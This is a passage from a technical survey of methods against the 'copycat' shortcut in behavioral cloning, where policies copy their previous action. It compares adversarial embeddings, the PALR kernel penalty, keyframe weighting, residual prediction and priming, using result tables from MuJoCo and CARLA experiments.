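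- The KL term is the bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and a spread for each number in the embedding, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The penalty grows as the distribution moves away from a standard normal one, which is the same for every input. The encoder therefore pays for each distinction it makes between inputs and keeps mainly those that improve the prediction.
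- The last term contains the adversary's error in predicting the previous action. Because of the minus sign, the adversary's training reduces this error while the encoder's training increases it. The adversary receives the mean $\mu_{e_t}$ instead of the noisy sample.

The weights were $\alpha = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ in every task. The formula combines all three terms, but the appendix describes training in two stages. The first stage trains the encoder against the adversary. The second adds the bottleneck to that encoder and trains the encoder and decoder together on the first two terms. In most tasks, stable training also required adding noise to the embedding before passing it to the adversary.

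### Rewards with and without each part

The table gives the mean reward ± standard deviation over five training runs. The two DAgger rows differ in how many situations the expert labelled.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain cloning with history | 1750 ± 146 | 293 ± 83 | 565 ± 80 | −64 ± 4 | 592 ± 124 | 820 ± 60 |
| Bottleneck alone | 2030 ± 88 | 473 ± 129 | 638 ± 101 | −70 ± 3 | 962 ± 189 | 1260 ± 68 |
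| Bottleneck and adversary without the current action | 1629 ± 287 | 322 ± 74 | 607 ± 58 | −55 ± 3 | 1310 ± 333 | 795 ± 398 |
| Target-conditioned adversary alone | 1970 ± 107 | 683 ± 132 | 696 ± 48 | −57 ± 4 | 929 ± 266 | 1260 ± 44 |
| Full method | 2150 ± 34 | 1086 ± 262 | 671 ± 61 | −54 ± 4 | 1296 ± 288 | 1250 ± 42 |
| DAgger, 100 labels | 2090 ± 34 | 978 ± 216 | 688 ± 47 | −52 ± 4 | 701 ± 133 | 1080 ± 86 |
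| DAgger, 1,000 labels | 2240 ± 14 | 1120 ± 203 | 812 ± 99 | −15 ± 2 | 2170 ± 174 | 1270 ± 22 |
| Expert | 2348 ± 5 | 1780 ± 0 | 4963 ± 47 | −10 ± 0 | 2428 ± 2 | 1336 ± 4 |

(On Humanoid, DAgger used 100,000 and 500,000 labels.)

The full method raised the average reward in all six tasks. The reward rose from 293 to 1086 on Hopper, closing 53% of the gap to the expert, and from 592 to 1296 on Walker2d, closing 38%. The method did better than de Haan and colleagues' masks in all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run both, and it didn't need to interact with the environment. The reward barely improved on Humanoid, where DAgger also stayed far below the expert even with half a million expert labels.

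DAgger with 1,000 labels did only slightly better than the full method on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. But on Walker2d it scored 2170 with labels equal to only 5% of the demonstration steps, and on Reacher it nearly matched the expert. In these two tasks, a small number of labels in the right situations helped much more than removing the copied action. One likely reason is that DAgger also shows the policy how to recover from unfamiliar positions, which no change to the embedding can do.

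The adversary's access to the current action matters, as the derivation predicts. Without it, the average reward was only 322 on Hopper and was lower than with plain cloning on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, however, the method did just as well without it.

The bottleneck alone beat plain cloning in five tasks, and on HalfCheetah it accounted for the entire gain. Because it has no information about which part of the history is the previous action, some of the improvement may come from simplifying the embedding in general. Removing the copied action may therefore contribute less than the comparison between plain cloning and the full method suggests. A recurrent network, tested at a reviewer's request, simplifies the history differently, by reading observations one at a time and compressing the past into a limited memory, but it did not help. It scored about the same as plain cloning on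 Hopper and HalfCheetah and much worse on Ant (−311) and Walker2d (190).

### Higher reward with worse predictions

Wen and colleagues tested on Hopper whether the adversary had removed the copied action. They trained a new network to predict the previous action from the embedding and the current action. Its error was $5.97 \times 10^{-3}$, compared with $0.38 \times 10^{-3}$ with the embedding from plain cloning. A network given only the current action had an error of $5.00 \times 10^{-3}$, so the adversarially trained embedding gave the network no usable extra information about the previous action.

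On held-out recordings of Hopper, the policy trained with the target-conditioned adversary alone predicted the expert's actions much less accurately than plain cloning, with an error of $9.48 \times 10^{-3}$ compared with $0.89 \times 10^{-3}$. Yet it earned more than twice the reward, 683 compared with 293. But higher error does not in itself improve reward. When the adversary did not receive the current action, the error rose further, to $14.62 \times 10^{-3}$, and the reward was lower.

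The appendix reports a smaller gap on Hopper, with a held-out error of 0.0049 for plain cloning and 0.0087 for the full method, a factor of 1.8. The paper does not explain why its two figures for plain cloning differ by a factor of more than five. In all six tasks in the appendix, the full method predicted the expert less accurately than plain cloning but earned more reward, so choosing between them by held-out error would have selected the worse policy each time.

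The full method also made the policies' actions harder to predict from the previous nine actions, again in all six tasks. This within-task comparison is better evidence than the plot across tasks, because the robot and its goal stay the same. But a less predictable policy is not always closer to the expert. On Reacher, the prediction error rose from $0.32 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.99 \times 10^{-5}$, about twice the expert's $1.46 \times 10^{-5}$, and the Walker2d policy also became less predictable than its expert. Some of this change may be jitter, which this measure does not separate from responses to the scene.

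### Little gain from images

The method clearly succeeds only when the policy receives a list of joint positions. A reviewer of Wen and colleagues' paper noted that when the policy received images, the improvement on Walker2d was too small to be convincing. The reviewer also objected that removing velocities was an artificial way to hide information. Wen and colleagues then tried two Atari games, using a β-VAE to compress the images. On Enduro, their method scored 27 ± 1, plain cloning 24 ± 4 and the expert 52. On UpNDown, their method scored 54 ± 3, plain cloning 50 ± 2 and the expert 64. They acknowledge in the published paper that the improvement on images is not yet significant.

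One possible reason is that removing a shortcut does not improve the policy's perception of the scene. In the traffic-light example, the method works because the camera misreads only 3% of the lights. If it misread 30%, a policy that used only the camera would start and stop erratically. Joint positions are exact, so a robot that stops copying its last action can rely on them instead.

Some image tasks may also involve little copying. Wen and colleagues found no sign of the copycat problem when they used behavioral cloning to train a Pong policy on a history of frames. De Haan and colleagues found that their Pong policy did worse when they printed the previous action on the screen, so whether the problem appears probably depends on how easily the policy can recover that action.

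### Measuring leakage without an adversary

Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023), kept the goal of the target-conditioned adversary but replaced the adversary with a formula. They first define the goal as conditional independence. Write $a_t^I$ for the imitator's action and $a_t^E$ for the expert's. A policy is free of leaked information if

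$$a_t^I \perp a_{t-1}^E \mid a_t^E,$$

which means that once we know the expert's current action, the imitator's action provides no further information about the expert's previous one. In the traffic-light example, the camera-only policy satisfies this condition and the copycat does not. Seo and colleagues prove that the policy satisfies it whenever the embedding $\varphi_t$ does, since the action depends on the history only through the embedding.

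They point out that an adversary used to enforce the condition measures only the leaked information it can detect. If it is poorly trained or too simple, the encoder can increase the adversary's error by making the information harder to read without removing it. Training the adversary better requires updating it several times for each policy update, which is slow and can be unstable. Using squared error also assumes that the previous action is normally distributed around the adversary's prediction.

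Seo and colleagues' method, PALR, instead adds a penalty called the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) to the imitation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{HSCIC}(\varphi_t, a_{t-1}^E \mid a_t^E).$$

For each value of the current action, HSCIC compares how embeddings and previous actions occur together with how they would occur if they were independent. With a suitable choice of kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two data points, its average is zero exactly when the condition holds. The calculation uses a batch of $n$ recorded examples:

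1. Compute the similarity of every pair of examples in three respects: their embeddings ($K_\varphi$), their previous actions ($K_p$) and their current actions ($K_c$).
2. For a given current action $z$, compute a weight for every example, $w = (K_c + n\lambda I)^{-1} k(z)$, where $k(z)$ lists the similarity of $z$ to each example's current action. Examples with similar current actions generally receive the most weight.
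3. Compute
$$w^\top (K_\varphi \odot K_p)\, w - 2\, w^\top (K_\varphi w \odot K_p w) + (w^\top K_\varphi w)(w^\top K_p w),$$
where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.
4. Average the result over the current actions in the batch.

The result is positive if, among examples with the same current action, those with similar embeddings also tend to have similar previous actions. Otherwise, the three terms cancel. The formula needs no additional network, so ordinary training can reduce the penalty directly.

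### Results with the kernel penalty

Seo and colleagues tested PALR on four of the MuJoCo robots, using 30,000 examples and histories of two or four observations. They also tested it on a CARLA lane-following task with 1,000 examples, in which the policy received features that a pretrained network extracted from three images. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives means over five training runs ± standard error. The "adversary" column shows results for their own implementation of Wen and colleagues' method.

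| Task | Observations | Plain cloning | Adversary | PALR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 31.9 ± 2.5 | 42.0 ± 2.4 |
| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 ± 3.4 | 36.9 ± 2.4 | 58.4 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 53.0 ± 2.7 | 63.1 ± 2.7 | 79.8 ± 2.3 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 81.9 ± 3.3 | 83.4 ± 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 ± 2.3 | 78.2 ± 2.8 | 86.4 ± 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 69.9 ± 2.6 | 79.1 ± 4.3 |
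| Ant | 2 | 56.3 ± 3.5 | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 59.6 ± 3.0 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CARLA lane | 3 | 52.5 ± 6.2 | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 72.9 ± 2.6 |

PALR had the highest average in every row, though on Ant it was hardly distinguishable from plain cloning. The gain of about 20 points on the CARLA task is notable because Wen and colleagues found little improvement with images. But PALR used features from a network already trained to recognise objects, and the task only requires the car to follow a lane.

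The adversary did much worse here than in 2020. On Hopper, where it had more than tripled the reward, it now scored no better than plain cloning when the policy saw two observations, and clearly worse when it saw four. To explain this, Seo and colleagues measured HSCIC between the policy's actions and the expert's previous actions during training on Hopper. PALR reduced this dependence, while the adversary did not. PALR's encoder could not have produced this reduction just by shrinking all the embeddings towards each other while the decoder magnified the differences again. That could lower PALR's penalty, but the task sets the scale of the actions, so it would not lower the dependence measured there.

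The adversary's failure on Hopper suggests that it needs careful tuning. It does not show that the 2020 result was wrong, since the demonstrations, networks and training settings all differed. The information bottleneck was no more reliable. When Seo and colleagues added one to plain cloning at the stronger of two settings, the average score fell in five of eight MuJoCo comparisons.

The HalfCheetah task also differs from its description. Seo and colleagues intended to remove velocities from all four robots' observations, but the documentation for HalfCheetah did not match the simulator's file. According to that file, the policy still received five velocities and lacked four joint angles. PALR's gains on HalfCheetah were therefore measured with an arbitrary part of the robot's state missing, and the policy may have been able to infer its last action from a single observation.

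Seo and colleagues also report that policies with more leakage scored lower in all four robot tasks. They obtained policies of different quality by varying the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that leakage caused the low scores, because more data should help a policy both predict the expert and control the robot. Comparing PALR with plain cloning is more informative because both used the same data.

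Every method failed on a second CARLA task, driving around a town. Plain cloning scored −3.1, PALR −1.5 and the adversary −7.0, where zero is roughly the score of a random policy. Seo and colleagues point out that about 60,000 of the 100,000 examples contain an observation that also appears with a different action. Removing the previous action cannot identify the right one if the recordings do not determine it.

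### Choosing the strength of the penalty

PALR's results depend on the penalty weight $\alpha$. The policy can copy freely when the weight is zero, but when it is very large, the policy can satisfy the condition by ignoring its input, since a constant action carries no information about the expert's last one. Seo and colleagues tried weights from 0 to one million on Walker2d and found that leakage kept falling as the weight increased, but the weight with the least leakage did not give the highest score.

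They therefore chose the weight for each task by running the trained policies and keeping the value with the best average score. The best weight was 10 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, 100 for Walker2d, and 1,000 for the CARLA lane task, where they tried no larger value. They tuned the adversary's weight the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is reasonably fair. But plain cloning has no such weight and received no equivalent search.

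This selection also weakens the claim that the method needs only recordings, because choosing $\alpha$ required interaction with the environment, even though training does not. The usual alternative, comparing errors on held-out recordings, would tend to favor the policy that copies. Seo and colleagues leave choosing $\alpha$ from recordings alone to future work.

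## Keyframe weighting: training harder on the moments when the expert changes its action

The adversary and PALR both try to remove the copied action from the policy's internal representation. In 2021 Wen and colleagues proposed a simpler method, which leaves the network alone and changes how much each training example counts. A copycat policy's few errors, at the moments when the expert changes its action, add little to the average loss, so giving those moments more weight makes copying more expensive. The examples that receive extra weight are called keyframes or changepoints. (They are different from key history frames, which are past images that some robot policies keep as their memory.)

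### From past actions to a training weight

The method has four steps:

1. Train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's action from its earlier actions alone, without any images, by minimising the average of $(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots) - a_t)^2$. The result, $\psi^*$, is the best copycat for these recordings.
2. Score each example by the copycat's error, called the action prediction error:
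$$\mathrm{APE}_t = (\psi^*(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots) - a_t)^2.$$
3. Turn the score into a weight $w_t = f(\mathrm{APE}_t)$, where $f$ never decreases as the score rises.
4. Train the policy on the full observation history, minimising
$$\sum_t w_t\,(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t)^2.$$

With a small dataset, the copycat could memorise the changes in its training data, so step 2 should score examples it did not train on. In CARLA, the policies used absolute error instead of squared error as their training loss.

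Wen and colleagues compared two choices of $f$. The step function gives weight $W$ to the examples with the highest scores, such as the top 10%, and weight 1 to the rest. The softmax function makes the weight grow exponentially with the score, relative to the other examples in the same training batch:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c\,\mathrm{APE}_i}}{\sum_j e^{c\,\mathrm{APE}_j}},$$

where a temperature setting determines the constant $c$ and so how steeply the weights rise. Calculating the weights took less than 15 minutes even for the largest dataset, and the finished policy runs exactly like an ordinary clone.

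### How much weight the change needs

The earlier traffic-light recording has 299 predictions and one change of action. Suppose the change has weight $w$ and every other frame has weight 1. A copycat makes one error, at the change, so its weighted loss is $w$. A policy that follows the light and misreads it 3% of the time has an expected loss of $0.03(298 + w)$.

| Weight on the change | Loss from copying | Loss from following the light |
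|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 8.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 |

The two losses are equal when $0.97w = 8.94$, so copying has the lower loss only when the weight is below about 9.2. A network that combines both clues switches from copying to following the light at the same weight, because the two strategies give different answers only when the clues disagree.

In the larger example of 100,000 frames that follow a braking frame, the expert changes its action slightly more often, and the weight needed is 6.2. With a weight of 10, the 485 real changes that the camera reads as green count as 4,850 frames, against 2,985 false green readings. The probability of throttle on a green reading rises from 0.14 to 0.62, and the car starts. Unlike ALICE, keyframe weighting doesn't need a record of the light's true color, because the expert's change of action shows that the light was green.

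The step function also needs a suitable threshold. The top 10% of the 299 predictions contains about 30 frames, but the expert changes its action in only one of them. The light-following policy's errors in the other 29 also get the extra weight, so copying still has the lower loss until $W$ reaches about 81. A 10% threshold suits CARLA's recordings better. Chuang and colleagues found that the squared distance between consecutive actions, with steering and acceleration each ranging from −1 to 1, was at least 0.1 in 9.0% of frames and below 0.001 in 68.8%.

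### Results in CARLA

Wen and colleagues tested the method in the dense traffic of the NoCrash benchmark, with a weight of 5 on the top 10% of examples. Policies with a history received seven images. All policies, including the baselines, also used speed prediction. The table gives successes and collisions per 100 episodes, averaged over three training runs, each tested three times.

| Policy | Success, speed given | Collisions, speed given | Success, no speed | Collisions, no speed |
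|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single image | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 48.4 | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 84.7 |
| History, plain cloning | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 52.1 | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 60.9 |
| History, keyframe weighting | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 42.6 | 36.8 ± 5.8 | 45.3 |
| History, adversary | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 50.3 | 27.4 ± 4.1 | 59.2 |
| History dropout | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 60.2 | 25.3 ± 5.4 | 66.8 |
| DAgger, 120,000 labels | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 60.0 | 28.3 ± 3.5 | 62.7 |

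When the policies received the car's speed, adding past images to plain cloning lowered success by about 10 points. Weighting recovered that loss but did no better than a policy that saw a single image. Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed is the main information past images could add in these recordings, which come largely from light traffic. Without the speed reading, the single-image policy was nearly useless, and weighting raised the success of the policy with past images by 11 points. Weighting also beat DAgger in both settings, even though DAgger had access to the expert.

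Three other ways of choosing the weights all did worse than plain cloning. Using a general-purpose statistical detector of changes in a time series gave 28.7% success with speed given. Sorting the actions into six groups and giving rare groups more weight gave 20.3%. Boosting, which repeatedly retrains the policy with more weight on the examples it gets wrong, gave 3.0%. The benefit of weighting therefore depends on which examples get more weight.

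The gain came mainly from fewer crashes, not from fewer stuck cars. If a collision ends the episode, then the episodes with neither a success nor a collision are timeouts. When the policy was given the car's speed, about 15 of every 100 episodes timed out with plain cloning and 14 with weighting. Without speed, the figures were 13 and 18. Copying can cause crashes as well as stuck cars. In one of the paper's examples, the plain policy keeps its speed and hits a slow car, while the weighted policy slows down.

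### What weighting did to the policy's errors

The table shows the loss on held-out recordings, multiplied by 100. Changepoints are the 10% of frames with the highest scores.

| Policy | Changepoints | Other frames | All frames |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed given: single image | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Speed given: history, plain | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| Speed given: history, weighted | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
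| No speed: single image | 11.06 | 4.32 | 4.99 |
| No speed: history, plain | 7.59 | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| No speed: history, weighted | 4.13 | 1.20 | 1.49 |

When speed is given, the plain history policy fits ordinary frames better than the single-image policy but does worse at changepoints, as expected from copying. Changepoints matter more here than in the traffic-light example because they account for about a third of the plain policy's loss. Giving them a weight of only about 2.2 would be enough to bring the single-image policy's total loss below the plain policy's. The weighted policy is more accurate at changepoints but less accurate on ordinary frames, and it has the highest average loss of the three.

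Without speed, the weighted policy is better on both kinds of frame. Its unweighted loss on the training data is also lower, at 1.67 compared with 2.17 for plain cloning, even though plain cloning is trained to minimise that loss. Copying was therefore not the best available fit in this setting, and plain training had settled on a worse solution than the network could represent. Wen and colleagues suggest that rebalancing the data helped the weighted policy avoid a shortcut in the optimisation. The inequality that motivated the method describes a different mechanism, in which training favours copying because it fits the recordings better.

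The policies also made smaller errors when they drove. The CARLA expert is a program, so it can supply the right action in any situation the policy reaches. The error relative to those actions fell from 0.11 to 0.07 with speed as an input and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it.

### Results on simulated robots

Wen and colleagues also trained policies for three MuJoCo robots from images. The policies with a history received two images. The table gives the mean reward over three training runs.

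| Policy | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single image | 601 ± 168 | 4 ± 5 | 481 ± 40 |
| Two images, plain cloning | 740 ± 35 | 615 ± 41 | 614 ± 107 |
| Step weights | 905 ± 135 | 470 ± 205 | 654 ± 53 |
| Softmax weights | 951 ± 117 | 819 ± 96 | 769 ± 97 |
| Adversary | 735 ± 106 | 270 ± 168 | 534 ± 99 |
| History dropout | 617 ± 111 | 96 ± 40 | 594 ± 61 |
| DAgger, 100 labels | 745 ± 157 | 936 ± 86 | 598 ± 26 |
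| DAgger, 1,000 labels | 1034 ± 45 | 822 ± 186 | 699 ± 111 |

Softmax weights improved on plain cloning for all three robots, while step weights lowered the average reward on HalfCheetah. The paper describes DAgger with 1,000 labels as marginally better than weighting on every robot, but in the table DAgger's reward is lower on Walker2d and practically the same on HalfCheetah.

The adversary never beat plain cloning when the input was images. But when the input was joint positions, weighting scored 641 on Hopper and 1023 on HalfCheetah, below the adversary's earlier 1086 and 1250. Weighting scored higher only on Walker2d, 1460 to 1296. So weighting seems better for images, but not always for short lists of exact measurements.

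### Two later papers, one set of driving runs

Chuang and colleagues tested keyframe weighting again in 2022 as a baseline for their own method, in CARLA without the speed reading. In dense traffic, it completed 41.9 ± 6.2 episodes out of 100, compared with 34.1 ± 7.5 for plain cloning. It also did better in the other five combinations of traffic, town and weather, though by only one episode in dense traffic in the new town. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), which proposes a different remedy, reports the same success figures and standard deviations for dense traffic, so the two papers evidently share these runs. Chuan Wen, the first author of the keyframe paper, is also an author of Chuang and colleagues' paper, so their test is not an independent replication.

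In these runs, unlike the earlier ones, the gain came from cars getting stuck less often. *Fighting Fire with Fire* reports that timeouts fell from 36.1 ± 14.5 per 100 episodes with plain cloning to 24.8 ± 7.9 with weighting. The remaining failures imply about 30 collisions for plain cloning and 33 with weighting. Weighting came with higher success in both the 2021 and 2022 experiments, but the evidence that it cures inertia comes only from the later runs, where timeouts varied widely.

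Chuang and colleagues also tested copying more directly. They took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one so that the car appeared stationary. Plain cloning switched to stopping in 40.9% of these frames, and the weighted policy in 23.0%. Yet a small network could recover the previous action from the weighted policy's internal features almost as well as from the plain policy's, with an error of 0.0504 compared with 0.0483. This fits the method, which discourages the policy from using the previous action but does not remove it.

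Weighting did not always help. *Fighting Fire with Fire* tested simulated robots whose velocity readings contained random noise. On HalfCheetah, weighting raised the reward from 639 to 1062. On Ant, it scored 2930 ± 1321, about the same as plain cloning's 2922 ± 1266. A policy with a single observation scored 4198. Ant was the only robot on which adding a history clearly lowered the reward, which is the problem weighting was designed to fix.

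### Noisy and arbitrary changes

A high score shows only that past actions did not predict the current one. The light may have changed, or the expert may have moved by accident. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could give noisy actions high weights and produce a bad policy. They had not seen this happen, but they recommend studying it. Their experts were programs and trained controllers, though, and a person steering a robot by hand would probably make more accidental movements.

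The deliberate disturbances in CARLA's recordings affect 10% of the expert's actions, and some of the recoveries that follow probably score highly too. Part of the gain in CARLA could therefore come from extra practice at recovering rather than from less copying. Counting how many of the weighted frames follow a disturbance would help test this.

The expert may also respond to something the learner cannot observe. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a CARLA expert that slowed down for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. Giving this early braking more weight in training would not have made the pedestrians visible to the learner. When the researchers instead made the expert brake later, once the pedestrian was more visible, policies trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians.

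### A different target from the expert's behavior

Even with unlimited recordings, weighting can change what the policy learns. With squared error, the best output for a given history is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_t a_t \mid \tilde{o}_t]}{\mathbb{E}[w_t \mid \tilde{o}_t]}.$$

If the history determines the expert's action, the policy that minimizes the weighted loss outputs that action whatever the weights are. Otherwise, giving more weight to changes shifts the output towards actions that differ from the previous one. Suppose an expert waiting at a stop sign has a 1% chance of setting off in each frame, for no reason the learner can detect. With a weight of 10 on the changes, the learned probability of setting off is $0.10/(0.10 + 0.99)$, or about 9%. A policy that samples from these probabilities would wait about 11 frames on average, compared with the expert's 100.

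The traffic-light policy has a similar problem. Once it follows the light, it applies throttle whenever it misreads red as green, which happens about 4.5 times in 150 red frames. It usually brakes again in the next frame, so the car moves in brief jerks.

Wen and colleagues found no general tendency for their policies to change actions too often. They repeated the earlier test that predicts each action from past ones, and the policies' actions were still more predictable than the expert's in all five settings. In CARLA without speed, the prediction error was 0.0074 for plain cloning, 0.0131 with weighting and 0.0160 for the expert. The measure has the weaknesses described earlier, and an average could hide a few badly timed changes.

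They did find that when the step function gave changepoints a very high weight, the policy fitted ordinary frames so poorly that the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Smaller adjustments made little difference, with success rates in CARLA of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3% at weights of 4, 5 and 6. But they chose the settings by comparing the trained policies' rewards, so tuning requires interaction with the environment, as it does for PALR.

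### Simpler scores in later work

Later methods have used the same idea without training a copycat network. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the expert's target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction to any point on its path changed by more than 0.5°. These frames made up about 40% of the data. They also kept a random 14% of the rest, which made a frame with a change about seven times as likely to remain, similar to giving it a weight of seven. Training on half the frames for twice as many passes gave a driving score of 5.6 on CARLA's secret test routes, compared with 5.2 for the full dataset. This supports the view that most frames without a change are redundant, but the gain is small and the test did not measure copying.

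They also found that removing the weights that favored rare target speeds raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on a set of short routes. A target speed of zero is common because cars wait at red lights, but it also appears when a car brakes for a pedestrian. Weighting by rarity makes both kinds of frame count less. This may also explain why weighting by the rarity of actions did so badly in 2021.

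Several papers have applied related methods to vision-language-action models, which control robots using images and written instructions. *FrameSkip* (2026) scores frames by how much the action varies, how well the action matches the visual change, progress through the task, and whether the gripper opens or closes. Training on the highest-scoring 20% of frames raised average success across three benchmarks from 66.50% to 76.15%. Its stated aim is to stop long stretches with little change from dominating training. Because the score combines several measures, the gain can't be attributed to action changes alone. *PDRVLA* (2026) takes about eight starting frames per second and adds every frame in which the command to the gripper or hand changes.

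*Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) addresses noisy changes more directly. It computes each frame's weight from the difference between the robot's commanded and actual positions. It smooths this signal and scales its changes by their level, so small fluctuations get less emphasis than large changes. The weights never fall below 1, so ordinary frames keep their original weight and important ones get more.

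## Changing the network: predicting the change in action and starting from the current image

Keyframe weighting penalizes copying more heavily without changing the network. Two designs from 2022 instead keep ordinary loss weights and change how the observation history feeds into the action. Residual action prediction, by Chuang and colleagues, processes the history in a separate branch that learns to predict changes in the expert's action. Priming, the method in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, gives the full network a first estimate of the action based on the current image alone.

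### A separate branch for the history

The residual design has two branches, which train at the same time:

1. The memory branch receives the observation history and predicts the residual, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, which is the difference between the expert's current and previous actions.
2. The policy branch receives the current image and, partway through, the memory branch's internal features $m_t$. It predicts the expert's action $a_t$.

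Only the policy branch controls the car. In CARLA, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{memory}} = 0.95\,|\hat r_t - r_t| + 0.05\,|\hat v_t - v_t|, \qquad L_{\text{policy}} = 0.95\,|\hat a_t - a_t| + 0.05\,|\hat v_t - v_t|,$$

where hats mark predictions and the second term in each is the speed prediction that Codevilla and colleagues introduced. Training minimizes the sum, but a "stop-gradient" where the branches join prevents the policy loss from changing the memory branch. Without it, training could teach the memory branch to pass on the last action, because that would improve the policy branch's predictions on the recordings.

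In Chuang and colleagues' example, a car is driving steadily when a pedestrian steps into the road. Until then, the residual is close to zero. When the expert brakes, it suddenly becomes large and negative. The memory branch can't predict this change from the previous action, only from the images, for instance by detecting that the pedestrian is moving towards the car's lane. The policy branch combines this information with the current image, which shows the pedestrian.

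### Why the features need not contain the last action

Predicting a residual of zero gives the same error as copying the last action, $|a_t - a_{t-1}|$. In the earlier traffic-light recording, a memory branch that always outputs zero is right in 298 of 299 frames. So, unlike keyframe weighting, the new target does not increase the penalty for copying. But the branch can now match a copycat's score without any record of the last action, and it can improve on that score only by predicting changes.

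Chuang and colleagues derive the target from a more general goal, which is to maximize $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$, the information that the features add about the current action once the previous one is known. This is hard to compute, so they use a lower bound:

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training only has to reduce $H(r_t \mid m_t)$, the uncertainty that remains about the residual given the features.

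Under the original goal, including $a_{t-1}$ in the features has no benefit, but the bound can create one. A stopped car can start but cannot brake any harder, so the last action limits which changes are possible. In the traffic-light example with a 3% camera error, a green reading means a 14% chance of a change if the expert was braking and about a 0.02% chance if the expert was driving. Recording the last action would improve these estimates. The benefit is small because the residual carries only 0.005 bits of information about the last action, compared with one bit for the full action. With absolute error as the loss, the benefit disappears in this example because the best single prediction is zero in both cases.

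If the features contain nothing about the last action, the policy branch can use only the green reading. It then assigns throttle a probability of 0.97, and the stopped car starts.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective cannot guarantee such clean features. When they tried to recover the previous action from $m_t$, the error was 0.0750, compared with 0.0483 for plain cloning's features. The higher error shows that $m_t$ contains less information about the previous action, but it is unclear how much remains without the error for a network given no features.

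### Starting from an estimate based on the current image

Priming also uses two networks. The first receives only the current image and outputs an estimate $\zeta$ of the action. The main network receives the whole history together with $\zeta$ and outputs the final action. Both learn to predict the expert's action, with a stop-gradient between them.

This design does not remove the shortcut, because the main network can still infer the last action from the history. $\zeta$ adds no new information, since the main network already receives the current image. In the traffic-light example, the best possible predictor would still copy the last action. Priming can therefore help only by changing which solution training reaches.

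*Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that networks learn simple functions of their inputs first. To copy the last action, a network has to compare images and infer how the car moved, but it can use $\zeta$ by just passing a number through. The paper supports this with a theorem about an idealized two-layer network. Suppose a linear function and some other function both fit the training data closely but disagree on unfamiliar data. Then, at a certain point early in training, the network's output is close to the linear function on both kinds of data.

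The theorem applies only loosely to driving policies, which are much deeper and train until they stop improving. It also assumes the inputs are fixed, while $\zeta$ changes as the first network learns. And if the policy received its last action directly, as Lee's drone did, copying would be as simple as using $\zeta$, so the argument would no longer give a reason to expect the policy to rely on the scene instead.

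A toy experiment illustrates the effect more directly. A small network was trained on 1,000 noisy examples of $1.5x^5 + 2x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, where this curve is close to $1.5x^4 + 2x$. It was then tested on $x$ between 1 and 2, where the two curves diverge. The table gives its error relative to each curve.

| Extra input | Error from the $x^5$ curve | Error from the $x^4$ curve |
|---|---:|---:|
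| None (zero) | 18.126 | 8.838 |
| $x^4$ | 9.062 | 0.258 |
| $x^5$ | 0.243 | 9.075 |

All three networks fitted the training range about equally well. With $x^4$ as the extra input, the network followed the wrong curve, although its training data came from the other one. Priming can therefore lead a network to a bad solution as easily as to a good one, and the paper lists the risk of choosing the first input badly as its main limitation.

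Results in CARLA also fit the argument. When the main network received the first network's late internal features instead of its final estimate, the success rate fell from 49.3% to 44.8%. With early features, which need more processing before they indicate an action, it fell to 39.8%, and timeouts rose from 12.0 to 28.1 per 100 episodes.

### Similar success, different failures

Both papers tested their methods on NoCrash with a history of seven images and no speed reading. They report the same baseline runs, so one table can show both designs, although neither paper compares them. The figures are per 100 episodes in dense traffic, in the training town and weather, averaged over three training runs.

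| Policy | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single image | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| History, plain cloning | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 ± 7.9 | 36.1 ± 14.5 |
| Average of the two policies above | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.0 | 15.0 ± 0.8 |
| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 ± 8.1 | 35.3 ± 9.6 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 ± 6.6 | 24.8 ± 7.9 |
| DAgger, 150,000 labels | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 35.0 ± 3.6 | 23.0 ± 7.1 |
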